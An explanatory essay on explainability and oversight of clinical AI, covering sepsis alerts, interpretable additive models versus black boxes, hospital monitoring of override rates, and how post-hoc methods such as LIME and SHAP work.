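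She can dispute each of these facts. She might say that her pulse is always fast, which the doctor can check in her old records. If someone has entered a wrong value, the doctor can correct it and see whether the alert goes away when the model next scores her.

But sepsis can make people confused, and many patients are in no state to argue at night. A right to contest the alert would protect them poorly if only they could use it, so the doctor has to be ready to contest it for them, with the same information. One doctor also can't fix a fault that affects many patients. If the model gives too much weight to routine antibiotics after every bowel operation, someone who can change the model or its threshold has to know about it.

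### Different detail for different people

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a way to divide the information in Britain's National Health Service. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the proposal is not NHS policy. Two NHS standards, one for software manufacturers and one for the organisations that use their software, already require a hazard log and a safety case. The hazard log is a list of known dangers and what people have done about them, and the safety case is the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards were written for predictable software and do not define what evidence an AI model's explanations should contribute.

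Gigiu would add that evidence to the existing documents and present it in three layers, with simplified outputs for clinicians, detailed audit trails for clinical safety officers, and technical diagnostics for developers.

Gigiu's worked example, a simulated sepsis warning system, uses SHAP, which estimates how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. Combining these estimates across patients showed that the model relied too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss sepsis that looked unusual. This finding went into the hazard log. Retraining improved the balance between these inputs, and clinicians reviewed examples on a dashboard that contrasted one case with another.

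With layers like these, the ward doctor might see three lines under the 30% score: pulse up since noon, platelets falling, antibiotics given. A fourth could give the score without the antibiotics, 22%. The safety officer could look up the model version, the exact inputs and what the doctor did next. The developers would see how much weight the model gave antibiotics across thousands of patients.

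Somebody has to choose what the top layer leaves out, and a bad choice could make the design fail. If the screen listed only the three most influential facts and antibiotics came fourth, the doctor would not see the most useful one, so clinicians should be able to open the next layer. Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework in a working NHS hospital and that methods like SHAP can give unstable results. Gigiu therefore treats explanations as supporting evidence alongside tests of performance and bias.

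### How much is enough

Information about an alert matters only if it could change a decision. Suppose blood cultures are worth taking at any risk above 5%, but antibiotics are worth giving only above 20%. The doctor suspects that the earlier antibiotics have inflated the score and thinks the true risk is between 10% and 30%. That whole range is above 5%, so the doctor can order cultures without learning more about the model. But the range includes risks on both sides of 20%, so knowing the reasons behind the score could settle whether to give antibiotics.

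This is a more precise version of a common recommendation. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes that hospitals match human oversight to clinical risk. For administrative tasks, auditing afterwards may be enough, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks in advance. The review adds that having a human in the loop is not enough if clinicians can't reliably detect errors or have no time to question the output.

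The amount of information also depends on what the software may do by itself. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, set out five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the software does | A sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Gives information | Charts the patient's pulse and blood counts |
| A1 | Gives advice | Raises the alert |
| A2 | Prepares an action, which a person must authorise for this patient | Fills in an antibiotic order for the doctor to sign |
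| A3 | Acts within set limits without that authorisation | Orders blood cultures itself |
| A4 | Manages care over time and adapts | Adjusts tests and treatment through the night |

The examples are illustrative. Liu and Liu classify each action separately, so one product can sit at several levels. At A2 they require the authorisation to be explicit and informed. A doctor who signs a ready-made order without knowing what drove the score would struggle to give that. At A3 no clinician judges the case before the software acts, so the hospital has to make its judgement beforehand. Liu and Liu would have the hospital write a safety case linking the software's permissions to evidence from that deployment. They also say hospitals need not move up the levels at all.

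A hospital shouldn't treat these levels as a scale of danger, though. Advice to remove both breasts is only A1, but if wrong it could do far more harm than an unnecessary blood test that the software ordered on its own at A3.

### What clinicians say they want

Interviews with clinicians give the intermediate view limited support. In the widest-ranging study, *Building a house without foundations*, McLennan, Fiske and Celi (2024) interviewed 59 intensive care professionals in 24 countries, including 41 physicians and 11 nurses.

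The clinicians disagreed about whether explanations were essential. One physician said that doctors need to know why the machine reached its conclusion, for their own understanding, for patients' trust and for legal reasons. A nurse reasoned that if she always has to explain her decisions, then "probably the computer also should". Others didn't mind a black box as long as it worked, and one physician said a big benefit of AI is that it "can do things that we can't understand". Another was comfortable with unexplained systems backed by good evidence, but admitted to being biased towards AI and thought it was probably still important to try to provide explanations.

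The study is a limited guide to what clinicians need now. The interviews took place between December 2021 and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the vast majority of participants weren't using AI at work, so they were mostly imagining what they would want. The researchers also chose participants for variety and found more through people they had already contacted, so the study can't show what share of intensive care staff hold either opinion.

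Mingels and Penders (2026) come closer to the intermediate view. They reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their usual work, and cared less about technical transparency. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. What clinicians wanted to know also varied with their role and the situation, which is a reason to doubt that one explanation screen will suit everyone.

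The interviews included only eight clinicians, all from one country. The original interviewers set out to study what information people needed, whereas the reanalysis addressed broader questions about knowledge, value and responsibility. Clinicians may also ask for something other than what would help them. Evans (2026) notes that some groups of health professionals care more about thorough evaluation showing benefit to patients than about explainability. None of this supports a general requirement to make every step available, although the intensive care clinician who asked for "the equation" shows that some people would use that detail.

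### Whether institutions will do the work

The intermediate view relies on institutions to test, explain and monitor their software, and the main objection to it is that they may not. If a hospital says it checks the model every March but never does, a doctor who reads that claim is worse off than one who reads nothing.

Hospitals often have little evidence to pass on. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had links to registered prospective trials, and only 3 had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde searched one trial registry and one publication database, so there may be other studies, but there would have to be a great many for most of the devices to have been tested. A hospital that wanted to vouch for most of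 these products would have to gather the evidence on patients itself.

Many hospitals could not audit an algorithm. Participants in McLennan and colleagues' study reported that, outside a few large hospitals in rich countries, nearly all intensive care units lacked both the technology to capture the necessary data and staff with the right skills. Even in most of the fully digital units, staff who had to verify the data regularly often confirmed large amounts without checking them in detail. An audit of an algorithm could easily become the same kind of formality.

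It may also be unclear who is responsible for this work. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the failure to assign responsibility for buying, testing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI, or to make the assignment work in practice. The Epic sepsis model is one of its four main cases. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that a new brief from the American Medical Association (AMA) gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA represents physicians, who have an interest in sharing the blame, but this doesn't make its division of responsibilities wrong.

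*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, a blog post by Yesil (2026), describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after it went live. Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors, and no published paper matching the description has turned up, so the finding remains unconfirmed. The post also overstates the finding when it says that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", because a hospital may monitor a tool without the published study mentioning it.

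Better-documented reviews have reached similar conclusions. Evans examined 32 guidelines and frameworks for developing and evaluating decision support, and found that none suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after release. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 11 studies. Two had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it. Without a record of disagreements, a hospital can't know whether its clinicians are able to judge the outputs.

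*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist that George Eliot Hospital NHS Trust in England drew up from its experience of deploying AI. The study assessed whether the checklist was feasible and sensible at that trust. It was not designed to show that the checklist would work elsewhere or predict which tools would cause trouble.

To answer the objection, a hospital would need to show results. It could start by running a model silently, as *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes. The software scores current patients, nobody on the ward sees the scores, and researchers compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Once the alerts are live, the hospital can record which ones doctors override and link those decisions to outcomes.

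Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis alerts in three months, and doctors act on 300 and dismiss 700. An override rate of 70% could mean that doctors are good at spotting false alarms or that they have stopped reading the alerts. The outcomes would help to tell these apart:

| | Doctors judge well | Doctors are nearly guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the 300 alerts they acted on | 120 (40%) | 50 (17%) |
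| Sepsis among the 700 they dismissed | 35 (5%) | 105 (15%) |
| Sepsis among all 1,000 | 155 (15.5%) | 155 (15.5%) |

The model performs identically in both columns, so an audit of the software alone would miss the difference. If the second column described a real hospital, its doctors could overrule the alert but would have almost no ability to judge when they should. The hospital could add the reasons for each alert to the screen and see whether the figures moved towards those in the first column.

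The outcomes are harder to collect than the table suggests. A doctor who dismisses an alert may not take cultures, so some cases of sepsis would never enter the record. To find them, someone would have to review a sample of dismissed alerts by hand. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, argues that researchers should stop repeating that monitoring is desirable and work out how to do it, including which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a model when outcomes arrive late or for only a few patients. A hospital should decide in advance what result would make it change the threshold or switch the model off, and name the person who will do it.

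If a hospital has done none of this, the ward doctor still has to respond to the alert. They can reasonably take it as a prompt to examine the patient again and order a cheap test or two, but they have no good reason to treat it as a 30% risk, because nobody has checked whether that figure is accurate on that ward.

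## Whether simpler models give up accuracy

Clinicians would depend less on institutions to explain a model if they could read it themselves. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they usually could. Rudin wants developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building opaque ones and explaining them with a second method. Rudin calls the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate a myth, and reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, despite working on many in health care, criminal justice and energy.

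If readable models are as accurate as black boxes, much of the dispute about black boxes disappears. London's warning about a "lethal prejudice" concerns hospitals that choose a less accurate model, so it does not apply where the two are equally accurate.

Rudin thinks there is surprisingly little evidence for the assumption that simpler models are less accurate. One example is a diagram from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no units on its axes and is not based on data. Rudin also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are worse.

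### Models that a clinician can read

An additive model is one of the main alternatives. It has the form

$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Here $E[y]$ is the probability of the outcome, such as death, and $g$ converts it to log odds, a scale on which separate contributions can be added. The number $b$ sets the baseline risk. Each $f$ is a curve showing how much each value of one fact about the patient raises or lowers the total. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

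In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues built a model of this kind from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. They plotted every curve, so a doctor can read each contribution to a patient's score by eye. The curve for age is flat and below zero until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point.

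Suppose an 86-year-old arrives with such a fever and is otherwise average. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Adding 0.35 for age and 1 for the fever gives −0.85, or a 30% risk. The doctor can see that most of the increase came from the fever, and that a similar patient with a normal temperature would have a risk of about 14%. These case reasons are exact, and no second program had to estimate them.

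Some facts matter more in combination. In these records, for example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest adults. An additive model can include a term for a pair of facts, and Caruana and colleagues display each of these terms as a coloured grid. Their method chose 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

Integer risk scores are simpler still. CURB-65 is one, and doctors have made hundreds of others, mostly by hand. Rudin's group has a computer search for the best one by minimising

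$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \lambda \times (\text{number of facts used})$$

In this formula, $s_i$ is the total score for patient $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part is small when patients who had the outcome get high scores. The second part adds a penalty, $\lambda$, for every fact the score uses, so the score includes a fact only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The points for each fact must be whole numbers between −10 and 10.

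Requiring whole numbers makes this very hard to compute, which is partly why doctors struggle to build accurate scores themselves. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items for a questionnaire that screens adults for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder before the software helped to finish it.

Short scores also leave less room for data errors. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. With five pieces of information, the figure would be about 5%. Hospital software often takes its inputs directly from the record, so typing errors may matter less there, but a doctor can still check five inputs at the bedside, which isn't possible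 with 130.

### How the asthma pattern came to light

The best-known argument for readable models is the asthma case, in which a model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, researchers first noticed this pattern in a model other than the neural network that London and most others describe.

A project in the mid-1990s compared several methods of deciding which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced written rules, one of which was that asthma meant lower risk. The team reasoned that if this method had picked up the pattern from the records, the networks must have picked it up too.

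The team could have repaired the network, for instance by removing asthma from its inputs, but they decided against using it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the network could have recommended sending them home. The team instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same false lesson about asthma but let them change the weight.

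Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, and its graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care. If further investigation confirmed this, they would delete or redraw those graphs.

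Other curves reflected quirks in hospital record-keeping. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded blood urea, probably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for people who looked well. The intensive care model in Bern had a similar fault, which researchers found only by going through its logs after it was in use. In an additive model, anyone who looks at the urea curve can see the fault before the model scores any patients.

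London defends the prediction as correct under the usual care, and also argues that even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care if the data had included more detail about treatment. That may be true in principle, but most of the patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care, so even detailed records would have given a model few cases without intensive care to learn from.

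In this case, a model that had learned the false lesson would score better in ordinary testing than one that a doctor had corrected, because past patients with asthma did well. Part of the neural network's lead in accuracy could therefore have come from patterns that would have harmed patients if used to decide who could safely go home.

Nobody can use the same records to check a correction made to a curve by hand. A doctor may know that asthma should raise the risk but not whether to add 0.2 or 0.8. The corrected model therefore also needs to be tested for the exact decision it will inform, as London insists models should be.

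People reading a model also notice only the patterns that surprise them. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps at age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact. If it came from less aggressive care, it would be the asthma problem in reverse, but few doctors would be surprised that very old patients are more likely to die. London warns that a readable model can make people too confident that its associations are causes, and this seems most likely to happen with a plausible curve like this one.

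### Many good models and a restricted choice

Rudin's explanation of why accurate readable models should often exist relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is below a chosen threshold. In symbols, if $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is the extra error that people are willing to accept, the set is

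$$R = \{f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

The larger the set of good models, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes this argument geometrically. It represents every possible model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$ of it. If four non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the set of good models, each ball must contain a simple model, so at least four of the good models are simple.

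The proof is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption that a simple model is always nearby. That seems plausible for a table with a few dozen meaningful columns, but it is not plausible for a scan, because no short formula in the brightness of individual pixels will behave like a network that can recognise pneumonia. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which Rudin wrote with two colleagues, limits its proof that simple models exist to cases where certain assumptions hold.

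A developer can get a rough idea of whether a good simple model exists by training several very different kinds of model on the same data. If they all do about equally well, the set of good models is probably large and probably includes a simple one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* presents this only as a correlation, and the test doesn't show the developer how to find the simple model.

Blackman and Veerapen's conclusion is compatible with Rudin's, though the two appear to conflict. Blackman and Veerapen argue that the best readable model can never beat the best model of any kind, so a demand for explainability carries a "non-negative performance cost". That cost can be zero, and Rudin claims that for many problems it is zero or close to it.

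There is also a reason why a readable model sometimes wins in practice. No hospital has the best possible model of any kind. It has the one that its developers managed to train on a limited number of patients, whose error has two parts:

$$\text{error of the trained model} = \text{lowest error possible for that kind of model} + \text{shortfall in training}$$

As Blackman and Veerapen argue, restricting the choice to simple models can never reduce the first part. But it often reduces the second, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the training data that don't hold in new data.

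In an invented example, the lowest possible error is 10% for an opaque model and 11% for a readable one. With data from 5,000 patients, the opaque model might have an error 4 points above its minimum and the readable one 1 point above, giving errors of 14% and 12%. With data from 5 million patients, those gaps might shrink to 0.2 and 0.1 points, giving errors of 10.2% and 11.1%. Which kind of model is more accurate can therefore depend on how much data there is.

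Blackman and Veerapen accept that some readable models can outperform some opaque ones. They point out that developers can also guard against accidental patterns by holding back some of the data for testing, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. This standard practice reduces the shortfall but doesn't remove it.

The Rashomon effect also complicates the use of readable models. Rudin notes that models with nearly equal accuracy can make different predictions, and that a small change in the data may lead an algorithm to choose a completely different model. Suppose five readable sepsis scores are equally accurate overall but put the ward patient's risk at 12%, 18%, 25%, 30% and 41%. A doctor using the fourth can see exactly how it reached 30%, but the reasons partly reflect the developer's choice among the five. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because medical experts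 can pick the model that makes most sense to them. It would also be useful for the doctor to see the range of estimates.

### Tables of patient data

Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables in which every column represents something easy to understand, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin finds that when developers have prepared such data well, complex models often perform no significantly better than much simpler ones.

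Caruana and colleagues tested how well five kinds of model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days. For the hospital readmissions, they trained the models on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 facts about each. One of the opaque models was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
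|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The two additive models did best on pneumonia, and the additive model with pairs practically tied with the boosted trees on readmission. The comparison doesn't include the neural networks of the 1990s, but Caruana and colleagues report that those networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them about level with the best additive model.

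The differences on pneumonia are small. When one patient who died is paired with one who survived, the best model gives the higher score to the patient who died in about 14 more of every thousand pairs than logistic regression does. The test group of 4,352 patients would have included roughly 470 deaths, so few that the gap of 0.003 between the two additive models could easily be due to chance. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop the method they were testing. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must be opaque to be accurate.

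However, the readmission model is interpretable only in a limited sense, because its 4,456 terms are too many for anyone to inspect as a whole. It can still provide reasons for individual predictions. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms for each patient by how much they add to the risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top six were all drugs, mostly chemotherapy, immunosuppressants and a treatment for nausea. Together they added about 1.5 to the score, which multiplies the odds of readmission by more than four. A doctor would recognise from this list a patient whose cancer was not responding to treatment.

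In some studies outside medicine, simpler models have also performed about as well as black boxes. Rudin reports that a three-rule model that used little more than age and the number of past offences predicted reoffending in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin found no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on the company's data, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* shows a single decision tree that matches the best black boxes at about 72% accuracy.

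Being able to read a model can help people improve it. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the results, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and reprocessing the data. The most accurate final models were simple ones. A comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't show this advantage because nobody can correct the data along the way.

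Tabular foundation models are the newest challenge to Rudin's position. They have already learned general patterns from many other tables before they are given a hospital's data, whereas an ordinary model learns from that data alone. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) lists 45 of them. It reports that in a study in *Nature*, one of these models, TabPFN v2, outperformed all previous methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows and took much less time to train. Its successor, TabPFN 3, can handle a million rows.

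TabPFN v2's lead substantially weakens the claim that the choice of algorithm hardly matters for tabular data. The pneumonia training set, with 9,847 patients, is the size at which TabPFN v2 led. But better results across a collection of datasets don't show how much accuracy a hospital would gain on its own data. An AUC improvement of 0.002 would hardly justify giving up a model that doctors can read, while one of 0.05 might.

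TabPFN is also opaque in an unusual way, because its prediction for one patient depends on all the past patients in the hospital's table. It takes that table as input along with the new patient and predicts the outcome without adjusting its weights to the hospital. To reproduce a prediction, the hospital would have to keep the table as it stood at the time.

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues propose scoring these models on six qualities, including how well clinicians can interpret their predictions, how fair they are to different groups of patients and how well they protect privacy. They find that the best model depends on the clinical task, because screening for iron deficiency and predicting heart failure call for different priorities. A hospital that compared the models on accuracy alone might pick one it couldn't use.

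### Images and free text

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy for images, and that interpretability is much harder to define for them. Rudin's answer is to copy experts, who explain what they see by pointing to parts of an image and saying what those parts resemble. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, add a layer to a neural network to store typical parts of training images. To judge whether a bird is a clay-colored sparrow, for example, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored sparrow parts and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

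A version for chest X-rays might show the radiologist a patch of lung beside a similar patch from an earlier patient with pneumonia. The comparison is part of the calculation that produces the answer, unlike a heat map from a second program. The method explains individual results better than most image models do, but an ordinary deep network still determines which patches count as similar, and the radiologist can't follow that part. Two patches might match because both show fluid or because both images came from the same machine.

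Another option is to split the task between two models. The pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues used had columns for findings on the chest X-ray, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. A hospital could use a neural network to fill in those columns and an additive model to combine them with the patient's age and blood tests. The doctor could check the X-ray to see whether there was fluid. This approach would lose any useful information in the image that doesn't fit one of the columns.

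Free text poses the same difficulty. A program can turn a doctor's notes into columns, and the readmission data included summaries of notes, but a long and puzzling history loses much of its meaning in a table. No risk score has come close to matching opaque models on such histories.

Recent evidence comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* in October 2026, reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, there were 304 hard cases, and physicians without reference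 materials got 22% of them right.

In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system being tested starts with a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis. It can then ask questions and order tests, and a second program answers from the full case file. If the file doesn't contain a result, that program makes up a realistic one so that the system can't guess that the test was irrelevant. A third program grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also records what the tests would have cost.

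These large differences make it hard to argue that hospitals should wait for a readable equivalent, but there are reasons to be careful with the figures. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the doctors were generalists, while in practice specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. A study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston is meant to test the system with real patients.

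The journal's cases are also published, so a language model's training data may include some of them. That is less likely to explain the system's lead on the emergency cases, which come from hospital records with restricted access. The lead was smaller on those cases but still 33 points.

The comparison was with doctors, not a simple model, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a readable model would give up. But nobody has a readable model that can take a patient's history in ordinary language and choose the next question, so Rudin's claim that accurate interpretable alternatives exist has so far not been demonstrated for this kind of task.

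MAI-DxO's opacity may matter less to a clinician than its complexity suggests, because the questions, tests and results are all on record and a doctor can often check a diagnosis against them. If the system suggests a rare infection and a culture then grows the organism, nobody has to know how the agents arrived at it. Opacity is still a problem when no test can settle the diagnosis, or when the system has ruled out the right diagnosis early and the doctor doesn't think to reconsider it.

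### More data and more complexity

A new model often differs from the old one in several ways at once, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the added complexity was responsible. In an invented example, a company replaces an additive model trained on 10,000 patients with a neural network trained on a million, and the AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.86. To find out why, someone has to train both kinds of model on both sets of patients:

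| | 10,000 patients | 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Half of the improvement came from the extra patients, and the hospital could have gained that half while keeping a readable model. The other half came from the network's complexity, which helped only when there was enough data. With 10,000 patients, the network did slightly worse than the readable model.

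The second version of the Epic sepsis model, which uses boosted trees, performed better than the first, but comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the more complex method. The hospitals had also tuned the second version to their own patients, and the first version's use of antibiotic orders may have hurt its performance. A logistic regression or additive model with better inputs and local training might have closed much of the gap.

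Caruana and colleagues did a cleaner test on the pneumonia data. Medical experts had divided each measurement into ranges for logistic regression, such as ages 40 to 54. When the researchers gave the additive model with pairs the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. Its whole lead over logistic regression was 0.014. Roughly two-thirds of that lead therefore came from using the exact measurements and letting each curve take its own shape, which adds complexity that doctors can still read.

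Larger datasets should favour more complex models, and the readmission results partly fit this. Logistic regression was 0.031 behind the best model on readmission, compared with 0.014 on the much smaller pneumonia dataset. But the additive model with pairs kept up with boosted trees even with nearly 200,000 readmission patients. These are only two problems, and they differ in much more than size, so they can't show at what size an additive model would begin to fall behind.

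For MAI-DxO, the gains came largely from better underlying language models. IT之家 reports that Microsoft tried the system with models from several companies, that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, and that having several agents cooperate improved the results further. Language models differ in size, training data and training methods, so these results still don't separate the effect of data from that of complexity. They do suggest that the system will improve as its components do, but a hospital would have to weigh that improvement against the need to test each new version.

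Rudin proposes two rules that would produce better evidence. Under the stricter one, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. London's argument gives no reason to object to this rule, since it would not make decisions about patients less accurate. In practice, it would be hard to decide whether two models perform equally well when the gap is 0.003 and the test group is small. The weaker rule would require companies that sell a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

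Companies have little incentive to do this voluntarily. Rudin notes that a firm can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but would struggle to sell three rules that fit on a card. Secrecy can also hide the fact that a model is simple, as it did with the first version of Epic's. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that COMPAS would be interpretable if its makers published it.

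The weaker rule would be easy to apply to the sepsis alert, because its inputs are already a table of pulses, blood counts and drug orders. A hospital that has trained the second Epic model on its own records could train an additive model on the same records. Suppose that at the same number of alerts, the boosted trees catch 60% of sepsis cases and the additive model catches 59%. The hospital would then have to decide whether letting doctors see how much the antibiotics added to a score is worth missing one more case in every hundred. If the additive model caught only 45%, the hospital would have a good reason to keep the boosted trees and look for another way to show doctors what led to each alert.

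## Whether explanations describe what the algorithm did

Hospitals that keep an opaque model can give doctors a post-hoc explanation of each output, which a second method produces after the model gives its score. Its value depends largely on its faithfulness, meaning how well it describes what the model did. If the screen lists a fast pulse and falling platelets as the reasons for a 30% sepsis score, but the score actually came from the patient's antibiotics, the doctor would be better off without the list.

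### How the main methods work

In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, researchers made heat maps of lung scans by masking one region at a time and recording how much the model's malignancy score changed. This method is easy to understand but slow, because the network has to process the scan again for every masked region. The researchers used only 20 images.

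Faster methods use the gradient, which measures how much the score for a diagnosis would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM does a similar calculation on a coarser grid deep inside the network and produces smooth blobs. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures.

LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on records similar to one patient's. The software makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the patient's record, with a pulse of 104 instead of 110, say, or a platelet count of 160 instead of 140. It runs the opaque model on each copy and fits a weighted sum to the scores, counting the copies closest to the real patient most heavily. It then presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

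The result depends on what counts as close. Suppose the model adds 8 points to the risk whenever the pulse is above 100. If the copies have pulses between 105 and 115, they all get the 8 points, so the pulse gets a weight of zero. If their pulses range from 80 to 140, the pulse gets a substantial weight. Both results are correct, but a doctor who saw only one could easily misread it.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The software tries small changes until the score drops below the alert threshold. It might report that there would have been no alert if the pulse had been 96, or if the record had contained no antibiotics. Counterfactuals are the easiest of these explanations to verify, because anyone who can rerun the model can do it. But many changes may cancel the same alert, and someone has to choose which to show. A counterfactual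 also describes the model, not the patient. Deleting the antibiotics from the record lowers the score without making the patient any less likely to have sepsis.

### Dividing up a risk score

SHAP divides the gap between a patient's score and the average score among the inputs. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

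Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs the model already has, and $v(S)$ is the predicted risk when only those inputs are known. The square bracket is the change in predicted risk when input $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$, so the formula averages the effect of $i$ over every order in which the model could receive the inputs.

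Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk with no inputs known, 20% with the patient's lactate, 12% with her age and 40% with both. There are only two possible orders, so each counts for half:

$$\phi_{\text{lactate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(20-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40-12) = 19$$

$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(12-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40-20) = 11$$

The two values add up to 30 points, the difference between the patient's 40% score and the 10% starting point. The doctor learns that both facts raised the score and that lactate raised it more.

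The doctor does not learn that most of the increase came from the combination of lactate and age. Lactate alone adds 10 percentage points and age alone adds 2. The other 18 appear only when the model has both, and the formula assigns half of them to each. Another model might predict 29% with lactate alone, 21% with age alone and 40% with both. Its two effects simply add together, yet the formula still assigns 19 points to lactate and 11 to age. If the doctor discarded the lactate result as a laboratory error, the predicted risk would fall to 12% in the first model and 21% in the second.

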